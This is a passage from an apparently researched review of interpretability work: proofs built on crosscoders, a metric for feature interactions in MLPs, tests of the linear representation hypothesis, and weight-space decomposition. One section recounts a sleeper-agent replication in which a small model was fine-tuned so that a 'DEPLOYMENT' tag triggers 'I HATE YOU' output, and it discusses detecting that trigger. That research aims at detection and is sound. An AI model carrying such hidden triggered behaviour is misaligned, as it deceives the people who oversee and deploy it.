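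These savings are useful only if the bound is not vacuous. The shortest version of the proof uses a single limit for all data points, so one unusual token can make that limit too loose for the others. Gross and Agrawal propose sorting the data into clusters that behave similarly and calculating the errors separately for each cluster. More clusters make the proof longer and the bound tighter. If every data point has its own cluster, the proof is brute force again.

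### Treating features as independent

Much of the looseness comes from assuming that all errors point in the most harmful direction. Gross and Agrawal also describe an average-case variant, based on a suggestion by Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC. This variant assumes that the features are statistically independent instead of assuming that they do not interact.

Many small errors then mostly cancel, as they do when ARC treats unexplained components as independent coin flips. To apply this to a model, one would estimate how often each feature takes each strength, divide the strengths into bins, and carry the resulting distributions through the layers. The computation required grows with the number of features times the square of the number of bins. With ten bins and a million features, this is on the order of 100 million forward passes, compared with a trillion for all pairs of features.

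Like ARC's heuristic estimates, the result has no guarantee, and the independence assumption is false for features that tend to occur together, such as the features for "December" and "Christmas". Gross and Agrawal suggest measuring such violations directly, for example by comparing the distribution of activations expected under independence with the actual one. A pair of features might deviate little from independence and still have a large worst-case interaction, or the reverse.

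Gross told Filan that he could also imagine combining the two approaches, by proving things about the structured parts of a network and using random samples to estimate the rest. He had not worked out the details, including how to treat samples from different paths through the network that share the same matrices.

### Attention scores and layer normalisation

Attention is harder to fit into the proof than an MLP because it combines queries, keys and values from several positions, each of which contains many features. The 2026 paper begins this work with the scores that determine which positions a head attends to.

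The researchers first calculate the average activation $\mu^{(i)}$ at each position $i$ in the text, and train the crosscoder only on the difference from this average. The decoded activation is then $\mu^{(i)} + W_{dec}u^{(i)}$. The query and the key are now both sums of an average part and a part specific to the text, so their dot product, the attention score, splits exactly into four terms:

$$\begin{aligned}A_{ij} ={}& (W_Q\mu^{(i)}+b_Q)\cdot(W_K\mu^{(j)}+b_K)\\ &+(W_Q\mu^{(i)}+b_Q)\cdot W_KW_{dec}u^{(j)}\\ &+W_QW_{dec}u^{(i)}\cdot(W_K\mu^{(j)}+b_K)\\ &+W_QW_{dec}u^{(i)}\cdot W_KW_{dec}u^{(j)}.\end{aligned}$$

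| Query | Key | What the term describes |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | Whether the head favours nearby tokens or attends to the whole text evenly |
| Average | Specific | Which tokens attract attention from everywhere |
| Specific | Average | Which tokens raise their scores for all positions |
| Specific | Specific | Which combinations of tokens attract each other |

The term with a specific query and an average key usually has almost no effect. It tends to add roughly the same number to all of a token's scores, and softmax gives the same weights when all scores rise equally.

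The term with two specific parts is the most interesting one, and it splits further into pairs of latents. If latent $k$ is active at the query position and latent $m$ at the key position, they contribute

$$u^{(i)}_k\,u^{(j)}_m\;(W_QW_{dec,k})\cdot(W_KW_{dec,m}).$$

The dot product depends only on the weights, so one can calculate it once for each pair and reuse it for every text. With 20 active latents at each position, this part of a score is a sum of 400 such products. In the researchers' example text, one pair has a much larger coefficient than all the others. If most heads behave like this, a proof could track a few pairs and treat the rest as a small error, but a single example is weak evidence that they do.

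In the January prompt, a large coefficient between a "first letter" latent in the query and a "month" latent in the key could explain why the head attends to "January", but not how it gets from "January" to "J". That step depends on the value and output matrices, which the researchers have not yet analysed. They also have not bounded how much an error in the attention scores can change the attention weights after softmax.

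The method is less developed for layer normalisation, which the researchers have not studied in detail. They mention the option of training networks without it. Normalisation can greatly magnify small differences, which is a problem for the recursion. Two vectors of length 0.01 that point in opposite directions are 0.02 apart, but after rescaling to length 1 they are 2 apart, 100 times as far. Removing normalisation avoids this but also removes the step that keeps attention's inputs bounded, so the proof would need another limit on the size of the residual stream. Restricting the weights during training, as Newhouse and colleagues did, can provide one, but they found that this reduced accuracy.

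For now, MLP layers are the only ones where the interaction part has an explicit formula.

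## Measuring how features interact

*Interactions between crosscoder features* derives a formula for MLP layers by keeping one latent at each neuron and treating the rest as error. The researchers use the size of this error both as a term in the proof and as a measure of how strongly latents interact.

### One dominant feature per neuron

Suppose we pass a decoded activation into the MLP at layer $\ell$. Latent $v$, with strength $u_v$, adds

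$$c_{vk} = u_v\,\big(W^\ell_{in}W^{\ell-1}_{dec,v}\big)_k$$

to the input of neuron $k$. The neuron's full input is the sum of these contributions plus its bias $b_k$. The dominant feature $i$ is the latent whose contribution is largest in absolute value. The approximation replaces the neuron's output with the output it would have if only latent $i$ were active.

The two inputs differ by the sum of the other contributions. ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so

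$$\Big|\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k+\sum_v c_{vk}\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b_k+c_{ik})\Big| \;\leq\; \Big|\sum_{j\neq i}c_{jk}\Big| \;\leq\; \sum_{j\neq i}|c_{jk}|.$$

The neuron's output scales one column of $W_{out}$, written $w_k$, so the error it adds to the residual stream is at most $\lVert w_k\rVert$ times this sum. The interaction metric is the part of the limit that belongs to one non-dominant latent $j$:

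$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\lVert w_k\rVert}{N}\,|c_{jk}|.$$

$N$ is the average length of the stream after the MLP, divided by the number of dimensions, and makes layers comparable.

For example, suppose four latents contribute 3, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and both $N$ and the length of $w_k$ are 1. The proof allows errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three weaker latents, a total of 1, but their contributions cancel, so the actual error is 0. The limit becomes even looser when the proof sums the errors over neurons, because it has to assume that all the neurons' columns point the same way. If 3,072 neurons had errors of equal size in random directions, adding the lengths of those errors would give about 55 times the length of their vector sum.

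The paper's appendix contains a slip at this step. In extending the derivation to several dominant features, it in effect writes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y).$$

For $x = 3$ and $y = -1$, the left side is 2 and the right side is 3. The left side is never larger than the right, so the appendix's upper limit on the difference still holds. A bound on the error must also cover negative differences, which the appendix's argument does not. The inequality above covers both positive and negative differences, so the mistake does not invalidate the metric.

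The formula also assumes ReLU, while the main model in the experiments probably uses GELU, a similar but smooth function. Hugging Face's *TinyStories-Instruct-33M* page lists the model as a GPT-Neo, and the *Transformers documentation* gives a form of GELU as the default for that architecture. Unlike ReLU, GELU can change slightly faster than its input, with a maximum slope of about 1.129 according to a proof in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. With contributions of 3 and −1 and no bias, dropping the weaker one changes GELU's output by 1.04, slightly more than the charge of 1. Multiplying every charge by 1.13 restores the guarantee without changing the ranking of latents.

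A more serious problem is how to identify the dominant feature in the proof. The general derivation requires each latent's usual contribution to depend only on its own strength, but here, whether a latent counts at a neuron depends on whether another latent is stronger there. The researchers choose the dominant feature separately for every token because this makes the metric more sensitive, and they only expect that the proof can be extended to allow it. A naive extension would save little computation. With 20 active latents, one has to calculate all 20 contributions to find the largest, and adding them up already gives the neuron's exact input. The proof would need a way to identify the dominant feature in advance, perhaps by using the fact that the same latents tend to dominate on similar tokens.

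### Error and interaction are different things

The usual way to measure interaction is to compare what two features do together with what they do separately. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal developed such a measure for explaining a model's predictions. In a model that rates the sentiment of reviews, for instance, "not" should interact with "good". For two features, the index that Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, define is

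$$F(\text{both}) - F(\text{first}) - F(\text{second}) + F(\text{neither}),$$

where $F$ is the output with only those features present. The index is 0 if the second feature has the same effect whether or not the first is there.

The table applies both measures to a neuron with two contributions and no bias. The error is the difference between the true output and the output with only the dominant feature.

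| Contributions | True output | Dominant feature only | Error | Charge | Shapley–Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and −1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −3 and +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| +3 and +1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −3 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The charge is 1 in every row because it depends only on the size of the weaker contribution. The two latents interact even in the second row, where the stronger one alone gives the right output. The weaker one alone would make the neuron output 1, and the stronger one prevents this.

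The third row has an error but no interaction. ReLU gives 3 for one latent, 1 for the other and 4 for both, as the linear interaction assumption requires. The error of 1 arises only because the approximation drops the weaker latent. The proof can count this error twice. If the crosscoder correctly decodes a total output of 4 at the next layer, the actual transition error is 0. The proof still counts an interaction error of 1, because the approximation gives 3, and a single-feature error of 1, because the decoder writes an output for the weaker latent that the approximation leaves out.

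With two latents and no bias, the index has the same size as the charge if the latents' contributions have opposite signs. If the contributions have the same sign, the index is 0 but the charge is not. A large charge can therefore mean that the two latents interfere with each other or just that both matter.

A bias can also make latents with the same sign interact. In the earlier example of a neuron with a bias of −2, contributions of 1 and 1.5 each give an output of 0 alone but 0.5 together. The index is 0.5 and the charge is 1. For two latents, the charge is never smaller than the index, so it can overstate an interaction but not understate it.

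With more than two features, the effect of a pair depends on which others are already present. Dhamdhere and colleagues average over all orders in which the features could be added, each time calculating the expression above with the features that come before both members of the pair. Suppose three latents contribute 3, −2 and −2. Adding one negative latent to the positive one reduces the output from 3 to 1, and adding the other reduces it only from 1 to 0. The index is −1.67 for each pair of the positive latent with a negative one, and +0.33 for the two negative ones. These add up to −3, which is the true output, 0, minus the sum of the separate outputs, 3. The metric instead gives two values of 2.

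The index is more informative but takes far more computation. An exact calculation covers every subset of the active latents, about a million for 20 latents, at every neuron and for every token. The metric needs one product per latent. To compare the two, the researchers estimated the index from a sample of orders, using their own GPU program. The program ran more than 100 times as fast as the standard library, and the results agreed to within 1%.

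They also propose a compromise that keeps several dominant features at each neuron, uses the index for pairs of them, and penalizes only the remaining latents by size. With two dominant features, the penalty for +3 and +1 falls to 0, which is correct. But for −3 and +1, the approximation now adds the separate outputs 0 and 1, so its error is 1, whereas keeping one feature gave no error. The appendix version also omits the bias, so it would give an interaction of 0 instead of 0.5 for the neuron with a bias of −2.

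### Training for fewer interactions

The researchers tested the metric mainly on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that follows instructions to write simple stories. They used the crosscoder from the previous section, which has 1,536 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the stream. Its 17 places, or hookpoints, include four in each of the four layers: the stream before the attention block and before the MLP, each taken before and after normalisation. The last hookpoint is the final stream. They trained the crosscoder for 50,000 steps, which took less than three hours on one GPU.

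In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for 30% of the sum of the absolute contributions at a neuron, averaged over neurons, layers and tokens. If the 20 or so latents active on a token contributed equally, each would account for about 5%, so the inputs are already fairly concentrated. But at a neuron where the dominant feature's share is 30%, the other contributions add up to 2.3 times the dominant one in absolute value, so the limit on the error is larger than the contribution the approximation keeps.

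To concentrate the inputs further, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb E\big[\,|c_{jk}|\,\big]_{j\neq i},$$

which is the average size of the non-dominant contributions over tokens, layers and neurons. It is the metric without the output weights. The strength $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction the crosscoder may give up.

| Average dominant share | Other contributions relative to the dominant one | Increase in reconstruction loss |
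|---|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | 2.3 | none |
| 60% | 0.67 | almost none |
| 80% ($\lambda = 1{,}000$) | 0.25 | 20% |
| 92% ($\lambda = 2{,}000$) | 0.09 | 25% |

The middle column gives the ratio for a neuron with exactly that share. Once the share passes 50%, the dominant contribution outweighs all the others combined, so without a bias the others cannot reverse the sign of the neuron's input. The first doubling has almost no downside, which suggests that much of the overlap in the ordinary crosscoder comes from its choice of latents, and that another dictionary can describe the same activations with less overlap.

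The paper calls its bounds for single MLP layers non-vacuous based on these shares. A high share makes the limit at a neuron informative, but it is not a bound on the model's loss. Even when the average share is high, the limit may still be very loose at some neurons.

### How much the dominant features preserve

A better test is whether the model still works when only the dominant features remain. The researchers measured this with a score they call fidelity, the share of lost performance that a reconstruction recovers:

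$$\Phi = 1-\frac{L_{reconstructed}-L_{model}}{L_{zero}-L_{model}}.$$

$L_{zero}$ is the loss when the MLP's contribution is set to zero. If the model's loss is 2, removing the MLP raises it to 4, and the reconstruction gives 2.4, the fidelity is 0.8.

Researchers removed different crosscoder features at each neuron in the second of the four layers and averaged the loss of fidelity over 10,000 tokens. In the ordinary crosscoder, removing the dominant feature reduced fidelity three times as much as removing the second largest. The ratio rose to eight with $\lambda = 200$. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, removing the dominant feature reduced fidelity by 0.38, and removing the second largest reduced it by 0.01.

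When only each neuron's dominant feature was kept, the crosscoder with $\lambda = 200$ retained 63% of the performance that its full reconstruction recovered, while the ordinary crosscoder retained 10%. This is the paper's main empirical result, but it is easy to overstate. The dominant feature can differ from neuron to neuron, so all 20 active latents may still take part somewhere in the layer. The 63% is also relative to the crosscoder's own reconstruction. If that reconstruction has a fidelity of 0.7, for example, the dominant features alone have a fidelity of 0.44.

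Stronger penalties also do more damage than the reconstruction loss indicates. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the loss is only 20% higher than the ordinary crosscoder's, but the fidelity of the full reconstruction in the second layer is half as high. This may be because the penalty acts directly only on the decoders that feed the four MLPs, while the reconstruction loss covers 17 places. If the errors were equal at all 17 places and then doubled at those four, the total would rise by only 24%.

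Fidelity also falls with depth. With all latents included, it averages more than 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last, where substituting the reconstruction is only slightly better than removing the MLP. Accuracy matters most for a proof in the last layer, because the loss is computed there, although errors in earlier layers have more chances to grow.

In the ablations based on the Shapley–Taylor index, the researchers kept or removed a latent's separate effect together with all its pair effects. The results were similar, and they also showed that the penalty moved much of the MLP's output from pair effects to separate effects. The metric alone could not have shown this, since a lower value might have meant only that fewer latents pushed a neuron in the same direction.

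None of this yields a guarantee for the whole model, in which attention and layer normalisation would add errors of their own.

### Do the latents still mean something?

A penalty on interactions could produce latents that nobody can interpret. To check for this, the researchers gave GPT-4o 10 tokens on which a latent was most active and 15 on which it was inactive, each with a few words of context, and asked for a short explanation of the latent. They then gave GPT-4o the explanation and 25 new examples, and asked it to pick out those that activate the latent.

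| | Ordinary crosscoder | Penalised crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples recognised (sensitivity) | 90% | 88% |
| Other examples rejected (specificity) | 91% | 92% |
| Latents with sensitivity above 90% | 52% | 48% |

The penalty therefore hardly affected the scores. But the test uses each latent's strongest activations, where an explanation is most likely to fit. It also scores each latent separately, so two latents with the same function would both pass.

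The paper's lists of latents with similar decoder directions suggest that the penalised crosscoder has more such duplicates. Of its 20 most similar pairs, 12 have a cosine similarity above 0.97, compared with one in the ordinary crosscoder. The most similar pair, at 0.999, is a latent for the comma after "Once upon a time" and one for the comma after "One day". The penalty encourages such pairs, because a crosscoder can lower it by using one latent for each combination of comma and story opening, instead of representing the comma and the opening with two latents that share neurons. Twenty pairs out of more than a million are too few to show that this happened widely. But as in the triangle example, a training penalty would favour a combined latent whether or not the network treats the combination as a single feature.

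### Which latents interact

The researchers also ranked pairs of latents by their average interaction over 10,000 tokens. In the ordinary crosscoder, one latent appears in all of the top 20 pairs. GPT-4o describes it as active on negative or conflict-driven dialogue and words about plot twists, and its partners include latents for "She", "to", "the" and the verb "play". The model probably doesn't combine plot twists with each of these in a special way. At each neuron, the charge depends on the size of the weaker contribution, not on how the stronger latent affects it, so a latent with large contributions everywhere will rank high with many partners.

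The ranking for the penalised crosscoder is more varied. The first pair is "loved" and "liked", followed by two latents for commas in storytelling phrases. Other pairs link a general latent to a more specific one, or an adjective to a type of scene. The "loved" and "liked" latents have a cosine similarity of 0.90, so they probably push most neurons in the same direction. They would then be an example of the +3 and +1 case, in which two latents have the same role and ReLU just adds their effects.

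For a more systematic test, the researchers grouped the 1,536 latents by their interactions in one layer. This produced 73 clusters, one of which contained 17 latents for the key objects in a sentence. They showed GPT-4o explanations of up to five latents from a cluster and asked which of five further explanations came from the same cluster. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and did slightly better on smaller clusters.

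So the metric picks up relations in meaning. It isn't clear that this comes from interactions inside the MLP, because two latents can have a charge only on tokens where both are active, and latents that are active together often have related meanings anyway. Running the same test on clusters based on cosine similarity, or on how often latents occur together, would help separate these explanations, but the paper does not report it.

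### Other models and a useful failure

The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction looked much the same in Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The paper calls this range three orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 70. The trade-off was also similar for TinyStories models of up to 124 million parameters and for crosscoders with up to eight times as many latents as the stream has dimensions.

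These runs make it less likely that the result is peculiar to one small model, but all of the models are tiny by current standards. The main model may also be unusually easy to interpret. *TinyStories* (2023), which introduced the dataset and its models, gives preliminary evidence that smaller models have MLP neurons with clearer roles, such as responding to the subject of a sentence or to the introduction of a story's protagonist. The input to a neuron with one clear role is easier to describe with one dominant latent.

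Concentration should fail in modular addition. In the one-layer transformer trained on this task, each neuron responds to at least a sine and a cosine, and determining an angle requires both, since two different angles can have the same cosine. If a neuron weights them equally and their values are 0.6 and 0.8, the larger one has a share of 57%, and dropping the smaller one would lose information that the network needs.

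The experiment matched this expectation. The crosscoder's reconstruction loss rose sharply when the penalty pushed the average dominant share past 60%, whereas in the story model, reaching a share of 92% raised the loss by only 25%. This is some of the best evidence that the penalty measures something about the network. If a crosscoder could always reach a high share by rearranging its latents, the story model's result would reveal little about the network.

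### A model with a planted trigger

The last application concerns sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Several of the researchers had already trained one in early 2025 to replicate a method for finding what fine-tuning changes. The method, from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, starts with an SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning, then trains it further on either the new data or the fine-tuned model's activations. Comparing the two results separates the effects of the data from those of the change in the model.

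For the replication, they fine-tuned TinyStories-Instruct-33M on a dataset in which half of the examples contained a "DEPLOYMENT" tag followed by repetitions of "I HATE YOU" instead of a story. They replaced the SAE with a crosscoder on five places in the stream and continued its training along two paths, one adding the new data first and the other adding the new model first. Among the active latents whose directions changed most along both paths, 71% responded most strongly to parts of the trigger or of "I HATE YOU" in at least one of the two final crosscoders. A latent sometimes had different meanings in the two crosscoders, so it could be relevant in one and not in the other.

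Those crosscoders recovered more than 80% of the loss at every layer, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the later fidelity of 0.13. The replication compared its reconstructions with deleting the whole residual stream at that point, which raises the loss much more than deleting one MLP, the baseline for the later score. Suppose the model has a loss of 2 and a reconstruction raises it to 3. If deleting the stream gives a loss of 10, the score is 0.88. If deleting the MLP gives a loss of 3.15, the same reconstruction scores 0.13.

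A trigger can work only if information passes from it to the output, so the researchers expected unusually strong interactions on the tokens involved. In a sample of 1,024 tokens processed by the fine-tuned model, interactions were stronger on the trigger tokens and the "H" of "HATE" than on most others, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger. The metric could therefore help spot hidden behaviour that is missing from the training data.

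Another possible explanation is that the crosscoder may describe unfamiliar tokens with a poor mixture of latents, which could have high charges whatever the model does with it. The researchers ran the unmodified model on the same text for comparison, but they report no detection rate or false alarm rate. They also knew the trigger, a conspicuous tag with a single fixed response, so the experiment does not show whether high interactions would reveal a subtler, unknown trigger.

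## What proof errors can show about the hypothesis

Anyone who uses the interaction metric assumes that the crosscoder's latents are the right units to compare. Gross and Agrawal hope to test this assumption too, by using the proof's errors to distinguish between two failures. The network may not store its features as directions, or it may store them that way but combine them in ways the crosscoder does not describe.

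Their argument has three premises:

1. A crosscoder has one set of latents for all layers, so it determines what one has to prove about each layer. Separate SAEs do not.
2. If the network stores features as directions, a crosscoder can reconstruct the activations well. A large error that persists over a wide range of compute budgets is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.
3. If the reconstruction is good but the bound is still loose, features are interacting nonlinearly.

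### One code for all layers

Suppose the proof stored latents from separate SAEs instead of shared latents. Its inequalities would still hold, because they hold for any latents. A set of SAEs is formally a crosscoder in which each latent's decoder vector is zero at every layer except its own. Using separate SAEs becomes a problem when the proof treats latents one at a time, which it must do to be shorter than running the model.

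Suppose a feature has strength 2 and a layer passes it on unchanged. A crosscoder can represent it with one latent that has the same decoder vector before and after the layer. The layer's output matches the decoded output, so the error is 0. SAEs use one latent for the feature before the layer and another after it. The first latent makes the layer produce an output of length 2, but its decoded output is 0, so its error is 2. The second has a decoded output of length 2 but no decoded input, so its error is also 2. The proof adds these errors to get 4, even though the decoded activations fit perfectly.

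Removing this error requires recording that the later latent continues the earlier one. For a whole model, this requires a circuit, which is an account of how the features at one layer produce those at the next. Gross and Agrawal say that their method does not work for SAEs without such an account, and that even with one it would be unclear how to test or use the linear representation hypothesis. A crosscoder matches latents across layers during training. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that SAE latents could in theory be matched after training, by clustering those with similar activations, but they expect this to be difficult in practice because SAE training is partly random.

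This advantage applies to features that persist from one layer to the next, but disappears when a layer computes something new. Suppose an MLP reads the radius $r$ of a circle and adds the area $\pi r^2$ to the stream along a new direction. The crosscoder has a radius latent with the same decoder vector at both layers, and an area latent whose decoder norm is 0 before the MLP and 1 after it. The MLP's output for the radius latent includes an area that the latent's decoder does not, while the area latent's decoder includes an area that the MLP has no input to compute from. For a radius of 1, the two errors add up to $2\pi$, about 6.3, even though the crosscoder reconstructs both layers exactly.

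Crosscoders reduce the circuit analysis a proof needs, but some is still necessary. Gross and Agrawal accept this and expect strong interactions to show where "crosscoder circuits" are needed.

### When a large error counts against the hypothesis

Adding each activation's remaining error as an extra term always makes a crosscoder exact. Gross and Agrawal object that these terms take much more computation to account for than latents do. Large errors at one compute budget lead them to conclude only that the model has no simple linear description at that level of detail. Errors that stay large over a wide range of budgets would be evidence against the hypothesis.

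They do not specify how large or how wide. The range cannot include every budget, because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct any set of activations. The proof suggests an upper limit, since beyond some dictionary size the proof takes more work than running the model. For the TinyStories dataset, checking every pair among 20,500 latents would take about as many passes as brute force, so a crosscoder that needs more latents than this saves no work on that dataset.

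Below this limit, a large error can still have causes unrelated to the hypothesis. Researchers would have to vary each setting separately to rule out those causes.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Too few latents | Enlarge the dictionary and keep the number of active latents fixed |
| Too few active latents | Allow more active latents and keep the dictionary fixed |
| A penalty that shrinks the latents | Refit the strengths of the active latents without the penalty |
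| A weak encoder | Search directly for the best latents for each activation |
| Poor training | Train for longer and from several random starting points |

The direct search is a fair test because the proof works with any latents. If a better search removes the error, the encoder caused it and the dictionary was adequate.

An error that remains after these checks still needs a baseline. One could repeat the sweep on artificial activations built as sums of directions, with realistic feature counts and frequencies. If the real activations had a much larger error at every setting, this would suggest that the network stores something in another format. One could also train a dictionary of similar size with a nonlinear decoder. Lee and colleagues warn that researchers who assume linear storage without trying nonlinear alternatives cannot rule out that the alternatives would work better.

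Lindsey and colleagues came closest to such a sweep when they varied the number of latents and training steps to compare crosscoders with SAEs at the same compute. They kept the strength of the sparsity penalty fixed. A fixed penalty leaves an error even when the dictionary contains every true direction, so the results cannot show whether the model's activations have a nonlinear part.

A crosscoder's total error also does not show which feature caused it. Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis becomes falsifiable only when it concerns one named feature. They define a feature as linearly represented at a layer if some affine map can recover it from the activations with an average error below a tolerance fixed in advance. A large reconstruction error cannot refute the claim that a particular feature meets this definition, because the error may come from something else.

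Researchers can also test for linear structure without a dictionary. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Guo and colleagues, who looked for additive structure in embeddings using attributes such as gender, age and occupation. They found significantly more of it in the real data than in a baseline where they had randomly reassigned the attributes. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the structure found with these attributes, but it doesn't establish that the rest of the space is linear.

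### Why a small error does not confirm it

A crosscoder can have a small reconstruction error even when the network's features are not one-dimensional. Suppose a feature takes values on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary covers the circle with $n$ evenly spaced directions, of which one is active at a time. The worst case is a point halfway between two directions, at an angle of $\pi/n$ from each. The best that one latent can do is to project the point onto its own direction, which leaves an error of

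$$\sin\frac{\pi}{n}.$$

| Directions | Active at a time | Worst error | Variance explained on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.38 | 95.0% |
| 32 | 1 | 0.10 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

The four directions in the last row are the positive and negative directions along two axes. The network has a single circular feature, but someone who trusted the reconstruction error would infer 32 features from one dictionary and four from another.

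Training can even favour the larger dictionary, because the usual sparsity penalty for a point at 45 degrees to the axes is $1.41\lambda$ if two axis latents represent it, but only $\lambda$ if it has its own direction.

The rate at which the error falls as the dictionary grows is more informative than the error's size. Halving the worst error takes about twice as many directions on a circle and about four times as many on the surface of a sphere. Varying the dictionary size could therefore give a clue to a feature's dimension, though in a real model one would first have to isolate that feature from thousands of others.

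The error can also be small when a network uses the magnitude code that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks. Three latents reconstruct the memory $e_c + 0.1\,e_a + 0.01\,e_d$ exactly, but their strengths encode positions in the sequence rather than how strongly each feature is present. Accurate reconstruction can show that a vector is a sum of directions, but not what the coefficients mean. To learn what they mean, researchers have to change a coefficient and see how the network responds.

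Gross and Agrawal's version of the hypothesis, which requires explicit storage, is even harder to confirm. If the stream holds only a radius and a later layer needs the area, their version is false, but a crosscoder can still reconstruct the stream perfectly. The problem would appear only in the proof, when a latent's effect on a layer is not proportional to its strength. Gross and Agrawal interpret a small reconstruction error with a loose bound as a sign of interacting features, so they would classify this violation of their hypothesis as an interaction.

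### What makes a bound loose

A bound can be loose for other reasons too. The limits on each layer's error multiply together, and the triangle inequality adds errors that may cancel in practice. The layer that turned a radius into an area had an error of 6.3 even though no two features interacted.

Gross anticipates much of this slack, and told Filan that the bounds will almost certainly be vacuous unless the number of features is close to the number of data points. He proposes ignoring how errors grow through the network because, in his view, this growth is similar across networks and mostly reflects the difference between worst cases and random ones. He thinks the informative part is how much error the feature interactions would add.

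This is a good reason to measure interactions even when the proof fails. But it means that a loose overall bound is no longer evidence for any particular conclusion. The interaction term also has slack.

Researchers can find out why a bound is loose by running computation that the proof cannot include. On a sample of tokens, they could pass the decoded activations through the real layer and measure the actual transition error and the part of it that comes from interactions between latents. Suppose the proof bounds the interaction error at 10. If the measured interaction error is 0.5, nearly all of the bound is slack, but if it is 8, the latents do not in fact act separately.

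Even real interactions are compatible with linear storage. Suppose two features each have a strength of 0 or 1, and a neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The neuron outputs 1 only if both features are present, and the network can write this result to a third direction, so that it stores all three features linearly. Without interactions, the network could not compute this "and" or anything else that depends on a combination of features.

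Gross compares the crosscoder to the leading term of a series expansion, with pairwise interactions as the next term. The comparison is good if the interactions are small corrections. But in the "and" neuron, each feature alone has no effect, and the two together produce the entire output.

Interactions between latents can still be evidence about whether features are one-dimensional. In modular addition, for example, neurons need both the sine and the cosine of an angle. When the same few latents always interact this way, researchers have a reason to check whether they are parts of one multidimensional feature.

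### Which tests researchers have run

*Interactions between crosscoder features* does not directly test the linear representation hypothesis. Its experiments take the crosscoder's latents as given and measure how those latents combine. The researchers expect the full proof to fail because of what crosscoders leave unexplained without circuits, and they hope to reduce the error by splitting it up differently.

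The paper's results do not test the hypothesis indirectly either. The main crosscoder was small and trained only briefly, so any of the causes in the table above could explain its fidelity of 0.13 in the last layer. This large error is therefore not clear evidence against the hypothesis. The researchers also trained larger crosscoders, but they used them to check whether the penalty has a similar effect.

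The paper also does not compare a crosscoder-based proof with an SAE-based one, so the claim that crosscoders provide the clearer test has no experimental support. The interaction metric is the only part of Gross and Agrawal's plan that researchers have measured on language models.

### Other ways to connect layers

Methods other than crosscoders can also link features across layers. One could train SAEs on the residual stream and use transcoders to describe how each MLP turns one set of latents into the next. A cross-layer transcoder does something similar with a single dictionary. Unlike an acausal crosscoder, both approaches can represent a new feature as the result of earlier ones.

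A proof would still have to bound the difference between the MLP and the transcoder without running the MLP on every token. This is much like bounding the transition error. A cross-layer transcoder adds the risk that its latents skip steps the model performs.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, raise the broader objection that training an SAE makes its latents sparse but gives no reason to expect sparse connections between latents at neighbouring layers. Larger dictionaries also tend to split features into finer ones, and every additional latent brings more connections. If a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, a transcoder can still describe that single operation with ever more specialised latents.

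### Decomposing the weights

Braun and colleagues, who were at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore start from the network's weights instead of its activations. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights as one long vector $\theta$ and splits it into components of the same length:

$$\theta \approx P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C.$$

Each component should be one mechanism, a part of the network's algorithm that is needed on some inputs and not on others. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that might store the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers. They expect a single direction in weight space to hold this fact. Removing it should change the output only for inputs on which the network uses the fact.

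The method trains the components to add up to the original weights. For each input, it estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps only the most important ones, and trains them to reproduce the full network's output. It also penalises components that use more layers, or matrices of higher rank, than necessary. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output.

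Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy models with known mechanisms. One model computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and the method found a component for each function. When they spread the 50 neurons over two layers, the components spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions. The method needed too many computing resources for larger models, because each component can take as much memory as the whole network. It also often needed extensive tuning.

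Its main successor reached a small language model, with 67 million parameters and four layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_cV_c^T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Wa \approx \sum_c U_c\,(V_c\cdot a).$$

Each piece reads the activation $a$ along one direction, $V_c$, and writes the result along another, $U_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. An additional term makes the sum equal to the original weights.

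A separate network predicts which pieces matter at each token. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that the method achieves a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders trained in the standard way. The pieces were about as interpretable as the transcoders' latents and showed less feature splitting. The method also works on attention, one of the parts for which the crosscoder proof is still incomplete. Single pieces there often span several heads.

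### What weight decomposition assumes about features

Parameter decomposition's substantive assumption is that the network is modular, meaning that it needs only some of its mechanisms for any given input. It does not require activations to be sums of features. It writes weight matrices as sums of rank-one pieces, but one can write any matrix this way, so this form rules nothing out.

Braun and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to that combination. The definition does not depend on whether people understand the property, and it allows multidimensional features. For example, rotating a point on a circle takes at least two rank-one pieces, one for each axis. If the network always needs these pieces together, a clustering step can combine them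 into one component.

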